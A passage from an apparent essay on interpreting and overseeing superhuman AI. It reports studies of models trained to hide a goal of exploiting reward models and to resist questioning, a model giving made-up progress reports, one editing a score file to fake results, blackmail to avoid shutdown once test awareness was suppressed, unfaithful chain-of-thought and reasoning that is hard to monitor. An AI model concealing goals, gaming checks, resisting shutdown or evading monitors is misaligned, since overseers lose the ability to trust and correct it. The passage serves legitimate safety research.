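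In 2025 Marks and colleagues played a more demanding version with a language model. Developers often train a second network, called a reward model, to predict which answers people will prefer, and then train the language model to score well on it. Marks and colleagues gave their model the objective of exploiting errors in reward models and trained it to conceal that objective. Four teams then tried to find out what was wrong with the model. Amodei reports that multiple teams succeeded in an exercise of this kind at Anthropic, and that some of them used interpretability tools productively. That is encouraging, but it doesn't show that those teams would have failed without the tools.

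Sheshadri, Gupta and colleagues (2025), in *Open Source Replication of the Auditing Game Model Organism*, later planted the same objective in Llama 3.3 70B, a freely available model. They first trained it on invented documents describing 52 biases that reward models supposedly have, such as a liking for film recommendations, unnecessary decimal places and reminders to vote. They then trained it to prefer answers that exploited these biases, but left five out of this stage. The model also came to exploit those five more often, which suggests that it had learned a general aim and not just a list of habits.

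At that point, another AI model could question it and get it to admit what it was doing. Sheshadri and colleagues then trained it to resist such questioning, and its confession rate fell almost to zero, even when the questioner already knew the secret. They also had the model write the user's side of a conversation and continue a text about a strangely behaving assistant. Both of these indirect methods failed in the replication, although in the original study they had revealed something about the biases in 1.2% and 11.4% of samples, respectively. At the higher rate, an auditor who collected 20 samples would have had about a 91% chance of seeing at least one revealing text.

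Sheshadri and colleagues then examined the model's internal activity with a sparse autoencoder that other researchers had trained on the original Llama. Among the 20 features that were strongest at the start of the model's answers, one became active wherever the model exploited a bias, whether it was recommending a film or adding a decimal place. The same feature was active on the invented documents about reward models. The model's internal activity therefore contained a sign of the objective that its answers no longer revealed.

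But the researchers knew what they were looking for. In the original Llama, the feature was active mainly on chemistry and other technical subjects, with some activity on text about AI. An auditor who relied on that description might have overlooked the feature. Sheshadri and colleagues did not run another auditing game, and they say they are unsure whether the feature would have helped a team find the answer.

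Auditing games have the advantage of a known answer, but their faults are ones that people can recognise once they see them, such as a reminder to vote in a recipe. The teams also knew there was something to find. The games test whether auditors can uncover a concealed aim, which is only part of what they would need to oversee a system whose individual answers they cannot judge.

### Words that a model has not written

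A newer method looks for what a model is ready to talk about. *Verbalizable Representations Form a Global Workspace in Language Models* (Gurnee and colleagues, 2026) introduces the Jacobian lens, or J-lens. For each word in a model's vocabulary (strictly, each word or piece of a word), it finds the pattern of activations that makes the model more likely to produce that word, either immediately or later in the text. The calculation uses two formulas:

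J = average of ∂(final activations) ÷ ∂(activations at one layer)

word scores = W × J × (activations at that layer)

The first measures how much a small change at one layer affects the final activations, averaged over positions in 1,000 prompts. In the second, W is the set of weights the model uses to turn final activations into a score for each word. The full calculation also includes some rescaling, and it produces a ranked list of words for any moment in the model's processing.

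The averaging removes effects that are specific to a single context. Suppose strengthening a pattern raises the score of "fake" by 4 in one prompt and by 2 in another. The average effect is 3, so the pattern counts towards "fake". If the effects were instead +4 and -4, the average would be zero.

Anthropic's *A global workspace in language models* (2026) describes a test of whether these patterns affect the model's answers. Researchers asked Claude how many legs the animal that spins webs has. Claude answered "8" without mentioning spiders, but the word "spider" appeared in the J-lens list partway through. When the researchers replaced the "spider" pattern with the "ant" pattern, Claude answered "6". This shows that the pattern helped produce the answer, which a probe's success alone can't establish.

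Anthropic has applied the lens to its safety tests. One case comes from the system card for Claude Opus 4.5, the document in which the company describes its tests of the model. The model searched for news about interpretability, and the tester sent back invented results claiming that Anthropic had closed its interpretability team. The model ignored the results and reported made-up progress instead. From the transcript, an overseer couldn't tell whether it had missed the results, was hiding bad news or had taken them for a trick. The J-lens list at that point included "fake", "injection" and "fraud", which supports the last explanation. (An injection is an attempt to manipulate a model through text that it reads.)

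In a pre-release audit of Claude Opus 4.6, the model had to improve a system's performance score but instead edited the file containing the score. While it typed the false numbers, "manipulation" appeared in the list of words produced by an interpretability lens. An overseer could have seen the edit in the transcript, so the lens mainly added evidence that the model hadn't misunderstood the task.

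The most troubling result is that a model may behave better when it recognizes that it is being tested. Gurnee and colleagues gave Claude Sonnet 4.5 a scenario in which it could avoid being shut down by blackmailing an executive. It never did so in 180 trials, 30 for each of six versions of the scenario. But "fake" and "fictional" appeared in the J-lens list before the model had written anything, and in 71% of trials it stated in its reasoning that the scenario was a test. When the researchers removed the patterns connected with being tested, the model stated this in only 3% of trials and attempted blackmail in 13 of 180 (about 7%).

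By the 3/n rule, 180 attempts without a failure give an upper bound of about 1.7% on the failure rate. That bound would be too low for a model that didn't suspect a test, if the 7% is a fair estimate of how it would behave. It may not be, because removing patterns from a network is an artificial change that could have other effects. In most of the altered attempts, the model still refused, usually on the ground that blackmail is wrong. Even so, the experiment gives overseers a reason to distrust a clean record, and they could not have found that reason by running more tests with the same scenario.

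The lens also worked on models with planted faults. In a model trained to please biased reward models, the list included "reward" and "bias". In another, whose training led it to write sabotaged code, the lens showed words such as "secretly" and "fraud" at the start of answers to ordinary coding requests, even when the code looked normal. It showed no such words in an unmodified model.

These cases don't show how often such words appear when nothing is wrong, which matters for monitoring a model in use. Suppose one answer in 10,000 is deceptive, and a monitor flags 90% of deceptive answers and 1% of honest ones. Out of a million answers, it would flag 90 deceptive ones and 9,999 honest ones, so fewer than one flag in 100 would be correct. Overseers could still use the flags to choose which answers to examine more closely, but they couldn't treat a flag as proof of deception.

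Gurnee and colleagues don't claim that the lens would reveal all of a model's harmful reasoning. When they replaced the pattern for "Spanish" with "French" while a model read a Spanish passage, the model named the language as French but still continued the text in fluent Spanish. Well-practised skills seem to bypass the patterns that the lens detects, and well-practised misbehaviour might too. The basic lens also finds only concepts that match a single entry in the model's vocabulary. It can't name an idea for which people have no word, so it is poorly suited to finding machine-unique knowledge. This limit may be acceptable for oversight, because people already have words for the things overseers most want to detect, such as tampering and fraud.

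Most of these results come from Anthropic's study of its own models. The company has published code for applying the method to other models, and Nanda has replicated some of the findings on an openly available one.

### Using a model as a microscope

The vault's owner has to worry about tampering because her AI chooses and carries out plans. Olah has suggested avoiding this problem by using AI as a microscope. Researchers would train a model to predict data, study its internals to find out what it had learned, and then decide for themselves what to do. Cammarata coined the term "microscope AI" for this approach. *Chris Olah’s views on AGI safety* compares microscope AI with Google Translate. People normally use the program for its translations, but a microscope would give them access to the knowledge of languages inside the model.

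If people could use interpretability tools to extract what a system has learned and check it themselves, they would have much less need to oversee the system. Mathematicians did roughly this when they used a neural network to find a theorem about knots. Once they had a proof, it no longer mattered whether the network was trustworthy.

Olah himself agrees that microscopes probably can't compete with systems that act. A company whose AI runs a warehouse can respond in seconds, while a rival that first had to extract the AI's knowledge and teach it to staff might take months. He thinks people might be able to rely on microscopes for a while if the leading group of developers were far ahead of everyone else, or if the field came to value understanding more. Neither seems likely while companies are racing to sell AI agents.

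The work would also become harder as models improved. In the comments on *Chris Olah's views on AGI safety*, Olah guesses that AlphaGo Zero, a later version of AlphaGo that learned without human games, must have concepts that Go players lack. He hopes people could learn them, but expects that understanding such concepts will take more and more effort. A reviewer, Daniel Filan, replies that Go should have been a good test of the idea, but that as far as he knew, nobody had discovered anything new about Go by looking inside a program. The later study of AlphaZero's chess concepts partly answers Filan, but four grandmasters solving a few puzzles is much less than people understanding a model's method for running a company or a vault.

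It is also unclear how much safer a microscope would be. One commenter, Steven Byrnes, thinks the safety comes from the system not modeling what its outputs will cause people to do, which leaves it no means of manipulating them. Another points out that developers still have to train the model, and that it is a microscope only because of how they use it afterwards. For example, the vault's predictor would be a good microscope, but it would stop being one if someone connected it to a search for plans.

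### What a clean audit is worth

In 2025 Nanda argued that interpretability will not reliably find deceptive AI, because it can't show that deception is absent. An auditor who finds a feature for sabotage has learned something definite, but one who finds nothing may have examined an honest model or missed the pattern that mattered. A miss is hard to dismiss when 97% of a model's concepts are unmapped, as Amodei's figures imply for Claude 3 Sonnet.

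This is a strong argument against treating a clean audit as proof, but a clean audit can still be useful evidence. Olah describes an audit as a mulligan, a golfer's second try after a bad shot. If developers find a dangerous flaw before they release a model, they can discard it and train another. Suppose that 20 of every 100 models have a hidden harmful aim, and that an audit detects three quarters of these without any false alarms. Developers would discard 15 models, and five of the 85 that passed would still have the aim. The risk for a model that passed would therefore be about 6% instead of 20%.

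A second check reduces the risk further if it catches different faults. If it found half of the harmful models that the audit missed, the risk would fall to about 3%. This is a reason to use interpretability alongside tests of behaviour and limits on what a system can do. The benefit disappears if the checks miss the same faults. For example, reading a model's chain of thought and its J-lens list both depend on words, so both could miss a fault that the model never puts into words.

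Nobody knows how often audits would detect real faults in a superhuman system. Auditors can measure how often they find planted faults, but a fault that develops during training might look quite different, and a system that recognises an audit might behave differently during it. Barez and colleagues list false confidence from partial or incorrect understanding among the risks of using these methods for safety. A weak audit would make things worse if passing it led a company to release a model that it would otherwise have held back.

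An audit also becomes weaker evidence if developers use its results to train the model. Olah and his collaborators suggested rewarding models for how they reach their answers as well as for the answers. They warned that this might produce a model that only looks right in the interface people use to inspect it.

In 2025, Dan Hendrycks and Laura Hiscott argued that trying to understand AI systems mechanistically is misguided. One reason to agree is that people rarely understand complicated things by tracing every part. Filan makes the related point that people easily understand one another's ideas, yet neuroscientists would struggle to recover those ideas from a brain's wiring and chemistry. A model could likewise use familiar concepts that are very hard to find in its weights.

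This objection is strongest against plans to explain a model completely, such as Olah's translation of a network into readable code, and weaker against methods that look for a particular sign of trouble. The J-lens can reveal that a model has recognised a test without anyone tracing the calculations behind that recognition. Similarly, the vault's owner only wants to know whether the diamond is there. To rely on a sign of tampering, however, she needs to know when it will stop being reliable, especially if the AI starts using new methods. Understanding the mechanism behind the sign is one way to find this out before the diamond is stolen.

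## Whether explanations of a superhuman system can be reliable

Anyone who relies on an explanation of a system needs some reason to think it is right. An explanation of a superhuman system seems either to leave out part of what makes the system better than people or to be too complicated for them to follow. Barez and colleagues use the term "interpretability gap" for the difference between what models can do and what people know about how they do it, and warn that it may widen as models grow.

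### What a simple explanation leaves out

Rudin argues that any simplified explanation of a black box must be wrong somewhere, which is one version of the first half of the dilemma. In her view, people can't trust an explanation that agrees with the black box 90% of the time, because it is wrong the other 10% of the time and they don't know when. She concludes that they can't trust the black box either.

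An explanation that predicts 90% of a superhuman system's behavior may miss the part that matters most. Suppose a chess program and a grandmaster would choose the same move in 900 of 1,000 positions. An explanation based only on the grandmaster's principles would predict 90% of the program's moves, but it would fail in every position where the program plays differently from her. Those positions contain most of what makes the program stronger. Because a high average can hide this failure, researchers need to measure an explanation's accuracy separately on the cases where the system departs from expert opinion.

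An explanation can also predict a model's answers without describing how the model reaches them. The news organisation ProPublica approximated COMPAS, software that predicts reoffending, with a simpler model that included race, and claimed that COMPAS depends on race. Rudin replies that COMPAS might use only facts such as age and criminal history, which are correlated with race in the data. A model that includes race could then match many of COMPAS's predictions but misdescribe how COMPAS makes them. She suggests calling such models summaries of predictions.

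The computer scientist Roman Yampolskiy argues more broadly in *Unexplainability and Incomprehensibility of Artificial Intelligence* (2019) that for some decisions of an advanced AI, no explanation can be both completely accurate and comprehensible. He imagines a lender's neural network that uses 100 facts about each applicant. Listing all 100 facts and every weight would tell the applicant nothing useful. Naming the two most important facts would be clear but inaccurate, because the other 98 also contributed and might have changed the result.

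A short statement about this network could still be completely accurate if it claimed less. Suppose that a simpler model adds up points for the 100 facts and approves anyone who reaches 100. One applicant's income and missed payments together count for −60 points, and the other 98 facts can add at most 140. Her total can't exceed 80, so the lender can truthfully tell her that those two facts were enough for a refusal, whatever else her application contained. The lender couldn't give such an explanation to an applicant who scored 99, because almost any of the facts could have changed the result. Yampolskiy says only that some decisions are unexplainable. This example is consistent with that, but it shows that a complicated model can make decisions with simple, exact explanations.

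Yampolskiy also compares explaining a decision to compressing a file without losing information. There are eight sequences of three binary digits but only seven shorter ones, counting the empty sequence, so no method can shorten all eight and still recover each of them. Some sequences of every length have no shorter description, and Yampolskiy infers that some decisions don't either.

The mathematics is correct, but we can infer little from it about how often the problem arises. Most long sequences of random digits are incompressible, whereas a trained network can predict things only because its data contain patterns. The network that predicted the signatures of knots had about 300,000 adjustable numbers, and mathematicians replaced it with an equally accurate formula containing one new quantity. The four-colour theorem is better evidence for Yampolskiy's argument, because nobody has found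 a short explanation of it in 50 years.

He objects that an AI that made only decisions it could explain would pass over better ones. How much this matters depends on how much worse the explainable decisions are. Rudin calls it a myth that accuracy and interpretability must always conflict. When her team worked on predicting failures in New York City's electrical grid, the algorithms they tried differed in performance by at most 1% on the same data. Being able to interpret the results helped the team correct the data, which improved the predictions much more. Her claim is mainly about data made up of meaningful quantities, such as a cable's age, so it doesn't imply that a readable Go program could be as strong as KataGo.

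### What people can do with a complete explanation

In the second half of the dilemma, Yampolskiy argues that people could not understand some accurate explanations. Engineers can turn a neural network into a list of "if" statements that people could read, but the list would be too long for anyone to understand. He thinks the gap in intelligence between an advanced AI and the smartest human could be wider than the gap between an adult and a small child.

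People can sometimes use an explanation that they can't take in as a whole, though. Yampolskiy's own example is a chess program that justifies sacrificing its queen by showing that the sacrifice forces checkmate in 12 moves. If the opponent has three possible replies at each of 11 turns, the full justification contains 3¹¹ = 177,147 lines of play. A player wouldn't read them all, but she could choose any reply and see how the program refutes it, and another program could check the rest.

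Checking only a few lines could miss a flaw in the sacrifice. If a single line let the king escape, a player who checked 1,000 lines at random would have about a 0.6% chance of finding it, while a strong opponent would look for it deliberately. Even a complete check would establish only that the sacrifice works, and the player might learn nothing she could use in another game.

### Accuracy for a stated purpose

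A common reply to the dilemma is that an explanation doesn't have to be complete. The London Underground map shows correctly which stations are on which line but distorts distances and directions, so people can rely on it to decide where to change trains but not whether to walk. Orgad and colleagues propose a similar standard for interpretability, in which researchers state the problem an explanation is meant to solve, identify who will use it and for what decision, and then test whether it improves that decision.

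This reply deals with Rudin's 90% problem when people know where the explanation fails. If an explanation of a chess program is accurate for endgames but wrong about openings, someone studying endgames can still use it. Stating the explanation's purpose doesn't help if its errors are unpredictable.

The reply works less well for oversight, because overseers often can't say in advance which details matter. Suppose they want to know whether a system that sets drug doses ever behaves dangerously. An explanation may correctly describe how age, weight and kidney function affect the dose, but omit a rule that applies only to one hospital's records. The omission doesn't matter to someone choosing a dose elsewhere, but the overseers were looking for that kind of rule. They would do better to ask a narrower question, such as whether anything besides the patient's medical condition can change the dose.

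### Saliency maps that ignored the model

Some explanations have turned out to be unreliable for learning anything about the model. In *Sanity Checks for Saliency Maps*, Adebayo, Gilmer and colleagues (2018) tested several methods of drawing saliency maps. They replaced an image classifier's trained weights with random numbers, layer by layer from last to first. This destroyed what the network had learned, so a map that described the network should have changed a great deal.

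The maps from Guided Backpropagation and Guided GradCAM hardly changed. Those from Integrated Gradients still showed the outline of the bird in the photograph, although calculations revealed that the pixels counting for and against the answer had changed. Two simpler methods passed the test.

Adebayo and colleagues then trained networks on images with shuffled labels, so one picture of a zero might be labelled 7 and another labelled 2. The networks memorised more than 95% of these labels but could only guess on new images, because there was no pattern to learn. Some methods still produced maps that highlighted the digit's shape, as if the network had recognised it.

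The failing maps resembled the output of an edge detector, a simple program that outlines objects without using a trained network. People found the maps plausible because they would also look at a bird's outline to recognize it. *Don't Get Me Wrong* (2022) mentions later work showing that the results of such tests depend on the data, so the tests shouldn't be the only basis for ranking methods. Passing them is also weak evidence that a map is right, because a map can change with the weights and still be wrong.

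### A limit on feature attribution

Two widely used attribution methods, SHAP and Integrated Gradients, have attractive mathematical properties. They are complete, which means that the scores they give to a model's inputs add up to a meaningful total:

sum of the scores = output for this case − average output for the baseline cases

They are also linear, meaning that if a model adds up separate functions of its inputs, each input's score depends only on its own function. *Impossibility Theorems for Feature Attribution* (Bilodeau, Jaques and colleagues, 2022) proved that methods with these two properties can fail to predict how a model will respond to a change any better than guessing.

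A model with one input shows why. Suppose a lender's model uses only income, and gives a score of 0.3 to a baseline applicant who earns £20,000 and 0.7 to someone who earns £50,000. Completeness requires income's attribution to be 0.7 − 0.3 = 0.4. The score might keep rising above £50,000, or it might peak at £45,000 and be falling at £50,000. The attribution is 0.4 in both cases, so the applicant who earns £50,000 can't learn from it whether a pay rise would raise her score.

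The theorem generalises this. For any way a model might behave close to a particular case, and any attribution, some model has both. Suppose someone uses attributions to decide whether a score rises or falls with income. Let sensitivity be the chance of a correct answer that she can guarantee for every falling model, and specificity the chance that she can guarantee for every rising one. Then:

specificity ≤ 1 − sensitivity

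If she can guarantee being right about falling models 80% of the time, she can guarantee no more than 20% for rising models. She could do equally well by ignoring the model and answering "falling" at random 80% of the time.

The theorem applies when the possible models are flexible enough to bend in a few places, as neural networks are, and when the baseline includes cases far from the one in question. It doesn't apply to purely linear models. It also concerns guarantees that cover all the possible models, and explanation methods might work better on the networks that people actually train. Bilodeau and colleagues therefore trained networks on eight standard datasets and found that SHAP and Integrated Gradients performed close to random guessing there too. Simpler methods sometimes did better on tabular data, but none did on images.

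Such mistakes can affect real decisions. Bilodeau and colleagues cite a study of clinical trials in which researchers concluded from scores near zero that certain eligibility rules had no effect on the survival results, although such scores don't establish this.

*The Attribution Impossibility* (2026) gives a proof, formalised in Lean, that when inputs carry nearly the same information, no ranking of them by importance can be faithful, stable and complete at once. For example, a model might use patients' height in centimetres, and after retraining use their height in inches with equal accuracy. A ranking that is faithful to the model each time would change, even though nothing about the patients has changed.

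Bilodeau and colleagues recommend deciding exactly what one wants to know and then running the model repeatedly to find out. The lender could enter incomes of £51,000, £52,000 and so on, and see what happens to the score. This also works for superhuman systems, since nobody has to know the right answer to see whether the system's answer changes. It takes many more runs when inputs interact, because they have to be varied together. With 100 inputs there are 4,950 pairs to vary, and far more groups of three or four.

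### Reasoning that omits a reason

A language model's chain of thought is much easier to read than a map of pixels. In 2025 Anthropic researchers tested whether the chain of thought includes the real reasons for an answer. They gave models multiple-choice questions with and without a hint, such as a professor's supposed opinion. When a model switched to the hinted answer, presumably because of the hint, Claude 3.7 Sonnet mentioned the hint only about 25% of the time and DeepSeek's R1 about 39%.

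These omissions show that the written reasoning was incomplete, but the steps the models did write may still have affected their answers. *Lie to Me* (2026) reports that other researchers have tested this by cutting a model's reasoning short, inserting mistakes into it or rewording it. If a model gives the same answer after someone inserts a serious mistake into one step, that step probably had little influence on the answer.

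Models can also give unfaithful explanations when no hint has been planted. *Chain-of-Thought Reasoning In The Wild Is Not Always Faithful* (2025) describes models that give the same yes-or-no answer to two contradictory questions and support it with different reasoning each time. For example, a model might say yes when asked whether one river is longer than another, and yes again when the rivers are swapped. Models trained to reason at length did this less often than others, but they still did it sometimes.

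A chain of thought may be useful for monitoring even if it isn't faithful. In *Chain-of-Thought Oversight Requires Separate Evidence for Faithfulness and Monitorability*, Li, Ma and colleagues (2026) distinguish whether the written reasoning reflects the model's internal computation from whether a monitor can detect a particular behaviour from what it is shown. In one experiment, a monitor correctly identified which answers had changed because of a hint from an authority. But a rule that used only the final answers did equally well, and seven analyses of the model's activations failed to isolate a compact mechanism behind the change. The monitor's success was therefore not evidence that the reasoning was faithful, or that the monitor needed it.

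Written reasoning may be more informative on hard problems than on questions with hints. A model can pick option B without writing anything, so its written reasoning can easily omit why it did so. If a model needs several pages of intermediate results to plan a cyberattack, it is harder for it to leave them all out. Li and colleagues cite earlier work that similarly distinguishes reasoning as computation from reasoning as rationalisation. This supports some optimism about superhuman systems, as long as they have to do their difficult reasoning in words.

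That condition became less secure in 2026. According to Gizmodo, OpenAI's tests showed that GPT-6 Astra's chain of thought was substantially harder to monitor than those of earlier models. OpenAI says its evidence of possible evasion came largely from tests in which it told the model to evade monitoring. Astra uses looped Transformers, which run some of the same layers repeatedly and so can do more computation before producing a word. Fortune (2026) reports that several safety experts worried less about Astra itself than about other companies taking the technique further, until people could no longer read any of a model's reasoning. One of them, the former OpenAI researcher Daniel Kokotajlo, called for an industry-wide standard on monitorability.

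### When the system explains better than its audience can judge

Some false explanations are easy to reject because they are vague or contradict themselves. A system that is better than people at explaining would make fewer such mistakes. Suppose that true explanations convince an overseer 90% of the time and false ones 30%. If she starts out 50% confident that an explanation is true, finding it convincing should raise her confidence to 75%. If a more skilful system gets her to accept 85% of false explanations, her confidence should rise only to about 51%. Being convinced would then be almost worthless as evidence, but it would feel the same to her.

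The persuasion study by Hackenburg and colleagues, from the UK AI Security Institute, Oxford and elsewhere, suggests how this could happen. The models that beat champion debaters made about 37 checkable claims per conversation, which typically lasted 14 minutes. Checking them all at two minutes each would have taken about 74 minutes. The number of claims explained 89% of the variation in persuasiveness among the study's groups of persuaders, compared with 75% for the number of accurate claims. Accurate and inaccurate claims were about equally associated with changes of opinion.

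The listeners were poor judges of accuracy. Their sense that their partner had lied or made things up had almost no correlation (0.05) with the share of the partner's claims that were false. False claims were as strongly associated as true ones with listeners feeling they had learned a lot. Prior knowledge of the issue gave some protection, but the AI still had a 5.4-point advantage over human persuaders among people who knew more, compared with 7.0 points among those who knew less.

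When the researchers contacted people again in September 2026, typically ten months after the conversation, the AI's effect on their opinions had fallen from 12.9 points to 1.9. A temporary effect can still undermine oversight, because someone may need only a few minutes to approve a plan that can't be reversed.

A model can persuade people without deceiving them. The researchers told the models which position to argue for and asked them to use information, so the models were doing what their users wanted. Changing someone's opinion on a policy doesn't necessarily move it away from the truth, and a false claim might be an honest mistake. To show deception, researchers would need evidence, which the study didn't look for, that a model had information contradicting its claim and made the claim anyway to create a false belief.

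An explanation can mislead even without deception. Yampolskiy gives the example of a child who asks where babies come from. An adult may answer that a seed and an egg join in the mother's tummy, which is a simplification, or that a stork brings them, which is false. The child can follow both answers but can't tell which is closer to the truth. Developers who train a model to give explanations people like could reward false answers as easily as simplified ones. Yampolskiy adds that an advanced AI could fit its lies to the limitations of the person it was talking to.

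### Testing predictions and supposed causes

People who can't judge an explanation by how it sounds can still test what follows from it, for example by using it to predict what the system will do with new inputs. They can do this without knowing what the system ought to do. But the explanation has to make a fairly narrow claim, because anyone who could predict all of KataGo's moves could play as well as KataGo.

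The attack on KataGo is a successful test of this kind on a superhuman system. If KataGo overestimates the safety of a ring of stones, it should fail to rescue such a ring in new games, and a much weaker human player beat it by relying on this prediction. But this did not explain why KataGo made the mistake.

A test of whether an explanation helps people predict a system's behaviour needs a comparison group, because people can often guess that behaviour from their own knowledge of the task. Researchers could show some people the real explanation and others an equally plausible false one, then compare their predictions in cases where the two explanations imply different behaviour. The test would still miss behaviour that appears only on untested inputs, or only when the system doesn't detect that it is being tested.

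Researchers can also change the supposed cause inside the model and see whether the behaviour changes. Li and colleagues did this with DeepSeek-14B, an openly available reasoning model, while it looked for security flaws in code. A probe had found a direction in the model's activations associated with statements that the code had a flaw. For each piece of code, they replaced the activation along this direction with an average value.

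The model changed its verdict on 15 of 59 pieces of code. Doing the same with five random directions as controls changed between 5 and 11 verdicts, so much of the effect may have come simply from disturbing the model. The difference just missed the usual threshold for statistical significance. The result was a little clearer for the model's reasoning, where it stopped identifying a flaw in 13 of the 27 cases where it had identified one before.

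Intervening can miss a real cause if the model has another way to reach the same answer, because blocking the part it normally uses may then change nothing. Even when an intervention does change the answer, the label can be wrong. Changing a "security flaw" direction might alter the verdict because the direction represents suspicion in general. People could also judge DeepSeek-14B's answers for themselves, so the experiment doesn't show how well the method would work on a superhuman system.

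### Planting answers and teaching learners

If researchers plant the cause of a behaviour, they know what a correct explanation should contain. The hint experiments worked this way, as did the experiments that trained networks on shuffled labels. Auditing games use the same idea to test whether people can uncover a hidden aim.

Researchers could test an explanation method on a superhuman Go program by training the program to overvalue a useless pattern in one corner. They would check whether the method reported the pattern, and whether it reported similar patterns in an unaltered copy. The program could remain far stronger at Go than any of the researchers. However, researchers can only plant patterns they can think of, so success would show little about whether the method could find a concept that no person has.

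Researchers have also tested explanations of a superhuman system by teaching them to a third party. One study taught AlphaZero's chess concepts to grandmasters, but it had no control group.

An explanation can help a learner even if it is wrong about the cause. Sailors have long found their position by imagining the stars on a sphere that turns around the Earth, a method that works well for navigation even though the astronomy is false. Testing whether people learn from a system's explanations is therefore useful for those who want to learn from it, but less so for overseers, because the system could teach people a lot of accurate chess and still omit a fact that overseers need.

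### Checking each step

An overseer might be able to check a long argument one step at a time even if she could never have thought of it. If an argument has 50 steps, each with a 1% chance of being wrong, the chance that it contains at least one error is about 39%. If she catches nine errors out of ten, the chance that one remains unnoticed falls to about 5%. This assumes she checks every step equally well, which is doubtful when the argument comes from a stronger system, because the mistakes may be concentrated in the steps that are hardest for her to judge.

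Other AI models could do some of the checking, but Li and colleagues found that a panel of them was unreliable even when given reference answers. They asked three OpenAI models to judge DeepSeek-14B's analyses of computer code. Each judge saw the code, the model's reasoning, its answer and a reference answer, then classified the analysis as correct, partially correct or incorrect. The panel's verdict, decided by majority vote, matched the human label 42% of the time. Always answering "correct" would have matched 53% of the time.

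In one case, the panel unanimously accepted a claim generated by DeepSeek-14B that two human reviewers rejected. The claim was that a program would set aside too little memory if the character that marks the end of a text appeared in the middle. The program measured the text and set aside room for two copies and one end marker, so a five-letter word got the 11 places it needed. An extra marker in the middle would do no harm, because the measuring and copying functions would all stop there.

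Across three models, the panel marked only 4 of 34 incorrect analyses as incorrect. When Li and colleagues told it to require quoted code as evidence for each condition a flaw depends on, it accepted almost nothing. Two people with the same information agreed with each other moderately well, so the task wasn't impossible, but the panel couldn't use the evidence it had.

Step-by-step checking works much better in mathematics, where Lean can verify proofs that specialists had failed to find. But a Lean check doesn't show whether the steps match how the model found the proof, or whether the model left out something an overseer would want to know.

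### Measuring how often the tests fail

Chess endgames would be a good setting for measuring how often false explanations of a superhuman system pass such tests. Computers have worked out the correct result of every position with seven or fewer pieces, and some of the wins are too long for any grandmaster to find. Researchers could train a strong program to misjudge one type of endgame, then give players a mixture of true and false explanations of its play. The players would try to tell which explanations were true by making predictions, altering the program and checking lines of play.

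The researchers would know the truth about the positions and the fault they had planted, so they could count the players' mistakes. If players accepted 20 of 100 false explanations when they used one test and 5 when they used two, overseers would have some idea of how much to rely on the single test and on the pair. The researchers could then repeat the experiment with a language model that tries to make the false explanations convincing, and see how many more the players accept.
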